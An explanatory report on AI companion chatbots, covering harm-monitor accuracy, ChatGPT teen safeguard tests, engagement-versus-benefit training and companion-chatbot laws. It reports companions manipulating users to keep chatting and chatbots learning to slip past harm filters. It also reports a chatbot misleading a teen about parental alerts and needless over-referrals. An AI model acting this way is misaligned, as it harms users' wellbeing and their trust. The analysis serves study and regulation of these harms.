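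| Monitor | Harmful examples caught | Safe examples flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82% | 44% |
| CompanionGuard | 74% | 27% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 46% | 19% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16% | 3% |

CompanionGuard is a version of Llama Guard 3 that extra training greatly improved, but it is still too inaccurate to interrupt people on its own. If one reply in 100 were harmful, it would raise about 36 false alarms for every harmful reply it caught. The real number of false alarms might be lower, because the safe examples came from conversations that were about to go wrong, which made them unusually hard to judge. CompanionGuard was worst at detecting disregard, in which a companion ignores what the user has said, and was also weak at detecting manipulation.

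Claude Sonnet 5 labeled the examples in this test after reading whole conversations. When it judged each example as a live monitor would, without seeing what came next, it agreed with those labels only 72% of the time. The different instructions probably explain some of the disagreement, but seeing the rest of a conversation may also make the examples easier to judge.

*AICompanionBench* (Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma, 2026) tested how well 20 models could sort 2,123 real Replika conversations from Reddit into eight kinds of harm or none. Accuracy ranged from 26% for a small Llama model to 86% for GPT-4o. Manipulation was the hardest to identify. Even the best model was wrong about a quarter of the conversations it labelled manipulative. The share of harmless conversations wrongly flagged as harmful ranged from 3% for one small Qwen model to 90% for Mistral Medium 3.

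These scores are probably somewhat too high. One person labelled the conversations and then revised the labels while consulting the models' answers, which would tend to increase agreement between them. The definition in the models' instructions also included sexual conversations that the user had enjoyed, so a company that used it would interrupt adults during conversations they had chosen to have.

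A more promising use of a monitor is to pick out conversations for a trained person to read. A reviewer can tolerate a few false alarms more easily than a user can, but reviewing requires reading users' private chats.

### Referring people in crisis

When a user mentions suicide, most chatbots now suggest a hotline, a professional or a trusted adult. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* describes how the organisation tested ChatGPT for this before and after OpenAI launched its teen version in August 2026. Three psychiatrists first marked 201 of 390 mental-health prompts as serious enough to need a referral. Testers then sent them from accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

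| ChatGPT's reply | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Suggested a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave any of these or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the teenager to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The share of replies that named a hotline fell from 63% to 3% on prompts about depression and from 88% to 77% on prompts about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teen settings may not have caused the drops. Telling a parent may also help more than a phone number in some of these cases.

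More worryingly, the share of replies to the serious prompts that ended with a question fell from 28% before the launch to 2% after it. The earlier questions often checked whether the teenager was in immediate danger. A chatbot can't assess how urgent the situation is if it doesn't ask whether someone has taken anything.

ChatGPT can also alert a parent whose account is linked to the child's. Testers opened more than a dozen new linked accounts and talked explicitly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour, but no alert arrived. OpenAI says accounts have to be linked for about three hours before alerts work, but some of these had been linked that long. Two older accounts that had received hundreds of prompts over several weeks produced four alerts in total, one of them three days late.

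One of the invented teenagers in this test lived with an abusive father and wrote that he would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. The testers counted the missing alert as a failure, as they did for the others, but automatically alerting her father could have been worse than sending no alert. A human reviewer might have noticed the danger. According to a company statement in Slashdot's *OpenAI Faces Safety Scrutiny After Introducing 'ChatGPT For Teens'* (2026), a trained person checks each alert before it goes out.

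### Time limits and other friction

Friction means making a product slightly harder to keep using, for example by reminding users to take a break. It doesn't require the software to understand the conversation, so it can limit gradual harms that no filter would detect. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) promises break reminders and a "Quiet Hours" setting that lets parents choose when ChatGPT is unavailable.

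The reminders are meant to appear once a teenager has been active for 90 minutes within three hours, according to CNN's account on Slashdot. Common Sense Media's testers saw two in nearly 2,000 prompts, both in single chats with more than 150 messages. When they kept starting new chats, they saw none, even in three-hour sessions with close to 400 prompts. The software seems to track time in each chat rather than the user's total time. Teenagers could also get around Quiet Hours by changing the time zone on their device.

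OpenAI could fix both faults fairly easily by adding up time across chats and using its own clock. The reminders might still do little good, since someone who badly wants to keep talking can dismiss them. Reminders that the chatbot is an AI may not help much either, since people can know this and still feel that it has a mind.

A companion could also make it easier to leave. If a user says good night, it could say good night back and send nothing more until she returns. This requires no extra computing, and a tester can check it in a minute.

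### Estimating age

Protections for children depend on knowing which users are children. OpenAI's age-prediction model estimates this from signals such as the topics someone discusses, the hours they are active, how long the account has existed and the age they gave.

Common Sense Media tried to trigger the switch to ChatGPT's teen version from accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts about things like puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. They also said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT's replies acknowledged this and even gave the right age, but no account moved to the teen version. A parent who saw those replies could easily conclude that the protections were on.

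A week may be too short to test a system that relies on users' long-term habits, and adult testers may have revealed in other ways that they were adults. But a user's plain statement of age should surely count for more than the time of day they log on. The software could at least ask for proof when a user states their age.

Character.AI went further in late 2025 and stopped offering open-ended chat to users under 18. It capped their chats at two hours a day, then phased them out over several weeks. The ban doesn't need a monitor that detects manipulation, so it avoids most of the failures described above. It fails when the company gets someone's age wrong, because a teenager who passes as an adult gets the adult product with no special protection. It also takes companions away from teenagers who were attached to them. Nobody has published a good study of whether those teenagers were better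 off afterwards or went to another app.

### What developers say they want

OpenAI's stated aims have become more specific since the sycophantic update of April 2025. *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, an essay from inside the company, describes the goal as a chatbot that is warm but doesn't try to form emotional bonds or imply that it has an inner life. In October 2025, OpenAI added "emotional reliance" to the things it tests for. Search Engine Journal reports that the company defined this as unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life. OpenAI said a new default model gave 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of its standards. That is a large improvement if the tests are good, but OpenAI ran them itself.

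OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces the five values around which the company reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026, including human agency and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A companion that slowly isolated its user would violate this value, even if each reply were harmless.

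Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version much like the old one in practice. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. This matters especially for companions, where difficult cases include a lonely user who is happier for now.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend who cares about us is engaging, and should avoid encouraging reliance that people wouldn't endorse on reflection. It also says that if someone depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude should give that support and help the person find other sources of it.

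Independent tests suggest that the products do not yet meet these aims. Common Sense Media (2025) found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI had improved at handling explicit talk of suicide, but consistently missed other mental health conditions in teenagers. In October 2026, the organization gave ChatGPT its worst rating, "Unacceptable Risk", for everyone under 18.

ChatGPT received this rating because it missed more than 5% of serious cases in three of the organisation's five gravest categories, and the organisation considers that unacceptable in even one. Some other results were better. ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual role-play and generally gave no help with self-harm or extreme dieting. Clinicians thought much of its advice was sound.

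OpenAI's rules say ChatGPT shouldn't encourage emotional dependence in teenagers. But when a tester wrote that their friends thought they talked to it too much, it answered, "You don't have to stop talking to me", before and after the launch. It reliably suggested telling an adult about an aggressive brother or a stranger online, but rarely did so when the possible problem was the teenager's attachment to ChatGPT. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* also points out that teenagers can turn up the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm in its settings.

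### Adding guardrails or changing the goal

All the measures so far leave the system's main goal alone. A company that trains for engagement and then adds a filter is in effect choosing the reply *r* like this:

*r*\* = argmax *E*(*r*), over replies with *H*(*r*) ≤ *τ*

Here *E* is predicted engagement, *H* is the filter's estimate of harm, and *τ* is the most harm the company will accept. In the earlier example based on Chai's method, a woman said she ought to get some sleep. The hint at a secret scored highest, the question about her day came second, and the plain good night came last. If a filter blocks the hint as manipulative, the question becomes the top-scoring reply. No sensible filter would block the question, because it is harmless in itself, but it still keeps her awake.

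The system also searches for high-scoring replies whose harm the filter underestimates. Roughly this happened when Williams and Carroll filtered their training data and the chatbots learned from whatever got through.

Changing the goal means replacing *E* with an estimate of benefit, *B*. The company might ask users each week which conversations they were glad to have had, and train a reward model to predict the answers. If the woman is usually glad when she gets to bed on time, the plain good night could now score highest without any filter. The company would still want filters for emergencies, but they would no longer conflict with what the rest of the system is trained to do.

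*B* would be a proxy too. Weekly answers are fewer and arrive more slowly than clicks, and a companion could learn to make people feel glad about time they had wasted. Liu and colleagues suggest using parts of their benchmark as a training signal, but a chatbot trained on those scores would presumably learn to exploit them as well. Even so, optimising an imperfect estimate of benefit seems much better than optimising an accurate measure of time spent.

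OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) commits the company to optimising for users' benefit rather than for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. Outsiders can't easily verify this, because they see a chatbot's replies but not the scores that shaped them. In a discouraging example from Common Sense Media's tests, a tester claimed to have gone four days without sleep and to be hearing voices, and deep in the conversation ChatGPT asked which of two replies the tester preferred. Its system for detecting crises was apparently not connected to its system for collecting preferences.

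### What protection costs

A guardrail can hurt the person it is meant to protect. When a tester said they might have a crush on ChatGPT, it replied that it couldn't return the feeling but that they could keep chatting in a friendly way. Common Sense Media objected that this still allowed for a friendship. But a colder answer might have humiliated a lonely 13-year-old, and a sudden change of tone upset Replika's users in 2023. No refusal will suit everyone, but developers could test different wordings to see which ones lead people to talk to somebody else.

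People can also learn to ignore warnings if they see too many. Common Sense Media's clinicians judged that none of 30 prompts about ADHD needed a referral, but ChatGPT gave a referral in response to 27 of them.

Monitoring reduces users' privacy. Someone who suspects that a stranger or a parent may read the conversation might not mention suicide, and many people confide in chatbots because they don't want to tell anyone they know. A company that monitors conversations should at least be honest about it. In one test, ChatGPT told a user posing as a 16-year-old that it wouldn't contact their parents, although parental alerts were switched on.

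Finally, people can leave. Free programs such as SillyTavern let users run a character on their own computer with a model of their choice, which puts them beyond the reach of any company's filters. Suppose a new guardrail halves the risk for users who stay, while those who leave end up somewhere three times as risky as before. If a share *m* leave, the average risk compared with the old level is:

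0.5(1 − *m*) + 3*m* = 0.5 + 2.5*m*

The guardrail then does more good than harm as long as fewer than 20% of users leave. The numbers are invented, and nobody has published a reliable estimate of *m*. Setting up SillyTavern takes some effort, so most people probably wouldn't bother, but another app with weaker guardrails may be easy to download. The users who switch may also be the most attached, who have the most to lose.

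## What does the law require, and does it reach the incentive?

A law can hold every app to the same rule, so that careful companies don't lose users to careless ones, though it can do little about programs that people run on their own computers. So far lawmakers have mostly required notices and crisis plans, which leave companies free to profit from keeping people talking.

### Twelve state laws

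By September 2026, twelve US states had passed laws on companion chatbots. Those in New York, California and Hawaii already apply. The laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) identifies four main duties in these laws.

All twelve laws require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI system, and to have a protocol for detecting talk of suicide or self-harm and referring the user to help. All except New York's and Rhode Island's add protections for minors, such as measures against sexual content and tools for parents. Only some of the laws require companies to stop chatbots from posing as licensed professionals. Colorado's law applies this to dietitians and lawyers as well as therapists.

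Other sources give different totals. In May, DLA Piper's *Unpacking SB5* (2026) called Connecticut's law the seventh of its kind. Morrison Foerster's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law* (2026) lists eight states, and Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* lists nine because it includes Nebraska. The totals differ partly because states were passing these laws within weeks of each other, and partly because sources define the laws differently. MLex (2026) counted at least seven states in June, but only those that restrict how chatbots deal with minors. At least eight more state laws cover only mental health chatbots. Totals around a hundred refer to bills, most of which never become law. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts about 126 bills in 37 states.

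### California's SB 243

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user’s social needs", including by sustaining a relationship. The definition leaves out customer service bots, simple voice assistants, and video game characters that can talk only about the game. ChatGPT seems to fit the definition, since many people use it for company, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* predicts continuing uncertainty about general-purpose products.

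The company must clearly tell all users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might otherwise take it for a human. Most Replika users know they are talking to an AI, so this clause may not require anything of Replika. The company must also have a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. It must publish the details of this protocol on its website.

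When the company knows that a user is a minor, it must also tell them that the chatbot is AI, even if no one would mistake it for a person. It must remind the child to take a break at least every three hours during a continuing conversation, and take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling the child to engage in sexual conduct. That wording seems to leave out a romance told in words, as long as the character never tells the child to engage in such conduct.

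From July 2027, companies must report each year how many crisis referrals they made and which protocols they use. The state's Office of Suicide Prevention will publish the data, which won't show what happened after a referral. Companies must also warn users that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors.

The right to sue may prove more important than any of these duties. Anyone who suffers an injury because a company broke the law can ask a court to order it to stop, and can recover legal fees and either their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Suppose a company knows that a user is 15, and she chats for seven hours a day without ever getting a reminder. She should have had two a day, so over 30 days:

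2 × 30 × $1,000 = $60,000

This assumes that a court would count each missing reminder as a separate violation. She would also have to show that the missing reminders injured her, which could be difficult. The law doesn't replace other legal claims, so a family could also sue over a defective product.

The law has no clause on manipulation or on rewards for longer use, though its supporters wanted one. According to Tech Oversight Project's *Conservative Opposition to AI Moratorium Emerges, CA Advances Chatbot Bill*, the version that the state senate passed by 28 votes to 4 would have banned chatbots from manipulating engagement. An early draft from the California Legislature also required regular outside audits. Legislators dropped both the ban and the audits. They also added more exemptions; the draft that the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed in mid-2025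 exempted only customer service bots.

### Connecticut's draft and Connecticut's law

Several accounts of Connecticut's law describe wording that legislators later replaced. The earlier draft would have banned companies from giving minors an AI companion if it was reasonably foreseeable that the companion was "capable of" any listed harm, such as encouraging self-harm or engaging in romance.

That would have been a very strict test, because a model that encourages self-harm once in a million replies is still capable of it, and a popular app sends millions of replies a day. DLA Piper thought the law might therefore work as a ban on chatbots for everyone under 18. Tobey and colleagues still described Connecticut's law this way in September.

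The enacted text, the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026), instead requires measures that "meet or exceed industry standards" to prevent the listed harms. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 5* (2026) shows that a Senate amendment had changed the companion provisions by late April.

| | Earlier draft | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots covered | Any that simulate human conversation | Those that can sustain a relationship, with many exemptions |
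| Test for minors | Is the companion foreseeably capable of a listed harm? | Do the company's safeguards meet industry standards? |
| Sycophancy | No putting validation above accuracy or safety | No excessive praise intended to prolong use |
| Unpredictable rewards | Banned if meant to maximise time spent | Not mentioned |
| Who can sue | The attorney general, users and parents | The attorney general only |

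Companies can comply with the enacted test, which is an advantage over one that no language model could pass. But the law doesn't define the industry's standards, so a company with poor safeguards may still comply if every other company's are also poor. Tests like CompanionSafe could eventually provide a stricter standard, if regulators or courts choose to rely on them.

### Manipulation and rewards for longer use

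Connecticut's law nevertheless has an unusually precise list of manipulative techniques. From 1 January 2027, it will require companies to guard against companions that simulate loneliness, guilt or abandonment when a minor wants to end a conversation or delete an account. The list also covers discouraging breaks, isolating a minor from family or friends, and asking for a purchase to keep the relationship going. The companions in De Freitas and colleagues' farewell audit and the AI boyfriend whose arguments ended at a paywall used several of these techniques.

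The main weakness is that a technique counts only if it is "intended to extend interaction". Manipulative replies may well emerge from training without anyone planning them, so a company could argue that it didn't intend them. The attorney general might answer that a company that trains its chatbot to lengthen conversations plainly intends longer conversations. No court has decided this question.

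A further clause forbids "optimizing user engagement in any manner that disregards" the other protections for minors. This comes closer to regulating the incentive than anything in California's law, but a company may still train for engagement as long as it respects those protections. In the previous section's formula, the law rules out some replies but leaves predicted engagement, *E*, as the quantity to maximise.

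Idaho, Iowa, Oregon and Washington also have provisions on engagement. Tobey and colleagues say the usual duty is to prevent manipulative engagement or attempts to maximise engagement, for example through points or rewards. A score like Ani's, which rises as the user spends more time with her, is an obvious target.

But these provisions protect only minors. An adult gets a notice, a crisis protocol and, in Washington and Connecticut, some protection against a chatbot that claims to be human. If a companion begs a 19-year-old not to leave, none of the twelve laws' rules on manipulation applies. Legislators seem to have assumed that adults can look after themselves, which is reasonable when a chatbot is playing a jealous character in a story but less so when the user is isolated or ill. In *Letter to FTC re AI Chatbots*, Senators Scott and Gillibrand (2026) ask federal regulators to examine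 the effects on older adults, citing the New Jersey man who died after a Meta chatbot invited him to an address in New York.

### Is a chatbot a product, and is its output speech?

Adults can also sue under older law. Under strict product liability, an injured person doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless, only that the product was defective and caused the injury. Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* lists the usual claims against chatbot companies: unreasonably dangerous design, failure to warn, negligence, and misleading customers about safety.

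Courts have traditionally applied strict liability to goods such as cars, but not to the ideas in a book. In May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Judge Anne Conway treated Character.AI's app as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas or expression in it. She also let claims proceed against Google and the two founders. Futurism reports that she dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

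A missing age check is clearly a matter of product design. A character's message asking a 14-year-old to come home looks more like expression. But a language model's design determines what it writes, so design and expression are hard to separate. If a company's reward model gives a plain "good night" a low score, a lawyer could argue that the scoring is a design defect. That argument would reach the incentive more directly than any of the state laws, and adults could use it too.

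The companies' main defence is the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which limits the government's power to restrict speech. If a chatbot's output is protected speech, a court may refuse to hold its maker liable for it. Conway was not prepared to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", a qualification that the law professor Eric Goldman highlights in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. She left the question open for later in the case. The title of the law firm Akin's summary, *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025), therefore overstates the ruling.

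Conway also found that the company could rely on its users' right to receive the chatbot's "speech", according to the Free Speech Center. That lets companies invoke the First Amendment even if a language model has no rights of its own.

The *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) from FIRE, a free-speech group, argued that Conway's view was too narrow and that an appeals court should review her ruling immediately, because early decisions about a new medium have lasting effects. It also objected to her reliance on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a Supreme Court case about social media. Barrett had wondered whether a platform still expresses anything when it leaves its choices to an AI system.

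FIRE has a point that people choose to read what chatbots write, and that a government free to punish any output could punish political answers too. But nobody at Character.AI decided what the chatbot would tell Sewell Setzer, so it is unclear whose message a court would be protecting. The case settled before an appeals court could rule, and one trial judge's view doesn't bind other courts.

The state laws face the same uncertainty. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, courts have recently blocked a Virginia rule that limited minors' use of social media to an hour a day by default and a Colorado law requiring warnings on social media. Judges could treat break reminders for chatbots similarly. A rule against chatbots pleading with children who try to leave may be easier to defend because it resembles consumer protection, but it still regulates what chatbots write.

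### China, Europe and Australia

China regulates AI companions more tightly than any US state. Five agencies adopted national rules on 10 April 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Artificial intelligence authority governance in Interim Measures*). The rules took effect on 15 July, and providers can be liable for breaking them (Duball, *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*). A company must assess its service's safety and file a report with the provincial internet regulator before launch, and again when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*).

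Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) lists emotional dependence among the risks that led to the rules. A draft published in December 2025 would have barred companies from making it a design goal to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. The draft was not binding, but this provision addressed *E* directly and covered adults too.

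An assessment before launch could let a regulator ask how a company trained its chatbot, which outsiders normally can't see. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) also lists national security among the rules' aims. A government that reviews whether chatbots make users dependent can use the same review to control what chatbots say about politics.

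The European Union's AI Act protects adults from manipulation by any AI system. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban applies whether a technique is meant to distort people's choices or only has that effect. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

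The harm requirement is hard to meet. In the Jessie experiment, the "before you go" hook kept people for an extra 82 seconds on average, which hardly anyone would call significant harm. A regulator would need to show what such replies do over months, and that research doesn't exist yet. Article 5 separately bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, but that ban also requires significant harm. Article 50, which has applied since August 2026, requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious.

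In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. In 2025 it fined Luka €5 million for lacking a proper legal basis for using people's data, an adequate privacy policy and an effective age check. Under privacy law, an authority can act quickly, without proving that a companion made anyone ill. But the fine wasn't for making users attached to Replika, and Luka could comply fully and keep making them attached.

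Australia has focused on content. Its online safety regulator, eSafety, has registered industry codes that have applied to companion chatbots since March 2026. They require companies to keep children away from sexual material and content that encourages self-harm or disordered eating, using age checks where the risk calls for them. The maximum penalty is A$49.5 million. The codes do little to protect adults, or teenagers whose companion avoids such content but pressures them to keep chatting past bedtime.

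### The FTC and Congress

In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 3–0 to order seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, to describe how their chatbots work. It asked how they make money from user engagement, how they develop characters, and how they test for harm before and after release, according to Loeb & Loeb's *FTC Issues Orders to Companies Providing AI Chatbots*. Most of the state laws do not address how companies make money from engagement.

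The commission issued the orders as part of a study, in which it hasn't accused any of the seven companies of breaking the law. In June 2026 the chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex that he expected to publish the report in 2027, which would be quick, since such studies usually take about five years. He wants to understand the industry before bringing cases, and then to rely on established rules against deception, unfairness and false advertising. An advertisement promising that an AI companion cares about its user might be a good test of those rules, though he didn't suggest it.

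Congress hasn't passed a law on AI companions. In April 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved a bipartisan bill to keep minors off them, but committee members admitted that the bill would be hard to pass. The CHATBOT Act, from the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Brian Schatz, would instead require "family accounts" through which parents control how children use chatbots. Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026) calls the act an early test of whether Congress can write rules that survive a First Amendment challenge, since many state laws on children's online safety have failed one. Attempts to stop states from regulating AI at all had made little progress by June.

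### Google and the state bills

Companies have also tried to influence the state laws. In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska. All six closely resembled a law Oregon had just passed, but with changes that suited the industry.

Five of the six bills exempted chatbots inside another service, which could include some of Google's and Meta's. The bills also limited who could sue, in the strictest cases to the attorney general, and when a company had to treat a user as a child. Hawaii's, for example, required "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty".

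Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii. Neither Google nor the sponsors answered Transformer's questions about Google's role in the bills. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, an industry group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said he hadn't seen a model bill but that Google had been consistent about what it wanted.

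Similar wording in six states suggests coordination, but it doesn't show who wrote the bills, and legislators often copy each other. Hawaii's and Idaho's bills are now among the twelve laws. Commenting at a public hearing is also ordinary lobbying. The limits on lawsuits are the most worrying change, since an attorney general's office with a small budget may never bring a case.

Google supports some rules about engagement. Its paper *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* calls for a federal law that would ban gamified rewards for minors and require chatbots to say they aren't sentient. These rules are probably easy for Google to accept because its main chatbot has no affection score.

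### A duty of care, a ban, or neither

Some campaigners want a general duty of care, which would require companies to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. The *People-First Chatbot Bill*, a model law from the privacy group EPIC, would treat chatbots as products, making companies liable for harm caused by defects, and would protect adults as well as children.

American courts sometimes explain reasonable care with a formula from the judge Learned Hand. A company is careless if it skips a precaution when

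*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of an injury that it would prevent, and *L* is the size of the loss. Suppose that counting a teenager's time across separate chats would cost $200,000, and would lower the chance of a $10 million injury by 5 percentage points. The expected loss avoided is $500,000, so the company should do it. These numbers are invented, but many useful precautions, such as letting people say good night, cost almost nothing to build.

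A duty of care could cover training goals that a list of forbidden replies would miss. It would work less well for ordinary dependence, because courts are used to compensating people for deaths and injuries, not for time they regret spending with a chatbot. The probability *P* is also unknown for most chatbot harms, so companies and judges would often be guessing. A cautious company might respond by stopping its chatbot from discussing anything sad.

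A ban for minors is simpler and doesn't require anyone to identify manipulation, but it depends on age checks. Bagchi argues that a company can't verify that someone is a minor without invading their privacy. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for a technology policy think tank, Ambrose (2026) thinks legislators are copying measures that failed on social media, including age verification and blanket bans. Ambrose prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms, so that children don't lose useful tools.

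California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had a similar worry in 2025 when he vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill than SB 243. He wrote that its broad prohibitions might in effect ban children from using conversational chatbots. Since people mostly turn to general-purpose assistants for company, a ban could affect a few apps or a large part of teenage life, depending on how the law defined a companion.

On the other side, Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance told Transformer that weak laws would let legislators feel they had fixed the problem while children remained unprotected. This is a serious objection to relying on parental controls, which work only if parents use them and the software works as advertised. ChatGPT's parental alerts often failed to do so.

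The case against banning AI companions for minors is fairly strong while age checks remain unreliable, but it doesn't apply to regulating manipulation. A rule against pressuring users to stay when they say goodbye wouldn't require anyone to check identity documents or read private chats. It could also protect adults without taking the product away from anybody. Companies might still challenge it as a restriction on speech.

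### Signs of compliance

There is very little evidence so far on whether these laws work. Nine of the twelve haven't taken effect, and California's first annual reports aren't due until July 2027.

SB 243 requires break reminders for known minors during "continuing" conversations, but its text doesn't settle whether a new chat restarts the clock. ChatGPT didn't give these reminders in Common Sense Media's three-hour tests, where the testers kept starting new chats. If a new chat does restart the clock, this may be legal, and a child could talk all night without a reminder by opening new chats. Otherwise, OpenAI may be breaking the law, if it covers ChatGPT.

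Legal pressure has probably had some effect even without a verdict. Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chat to minors in late 2025, after families sued and the FTC opened an inquiry. Meta removed its rule allowing "romantic or sensual" conversations with children after questions from a news agency, with no new law involved. Bad publicity often accompanies legal pressure, so it is hard to tell which one companies respond to.

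Connecticut offers a chance to find out more. Researchers could repeat the farewell audit before and after 1 January 2027, using test accounts registered to 16-year-olds in Connecticut and in a state with no such law. The estimated effect on the share of manipulative replies would be:

effect = (Connecticut after − Connecticut before) − (other state after − other state before)

Subtracting the second change removes the effects of anything that happened everywhere, such as the release of a better model. It would also hide the law's effect if companies changed their chatbots nationwide, which they might well do to avoid running a separate version for one small state.
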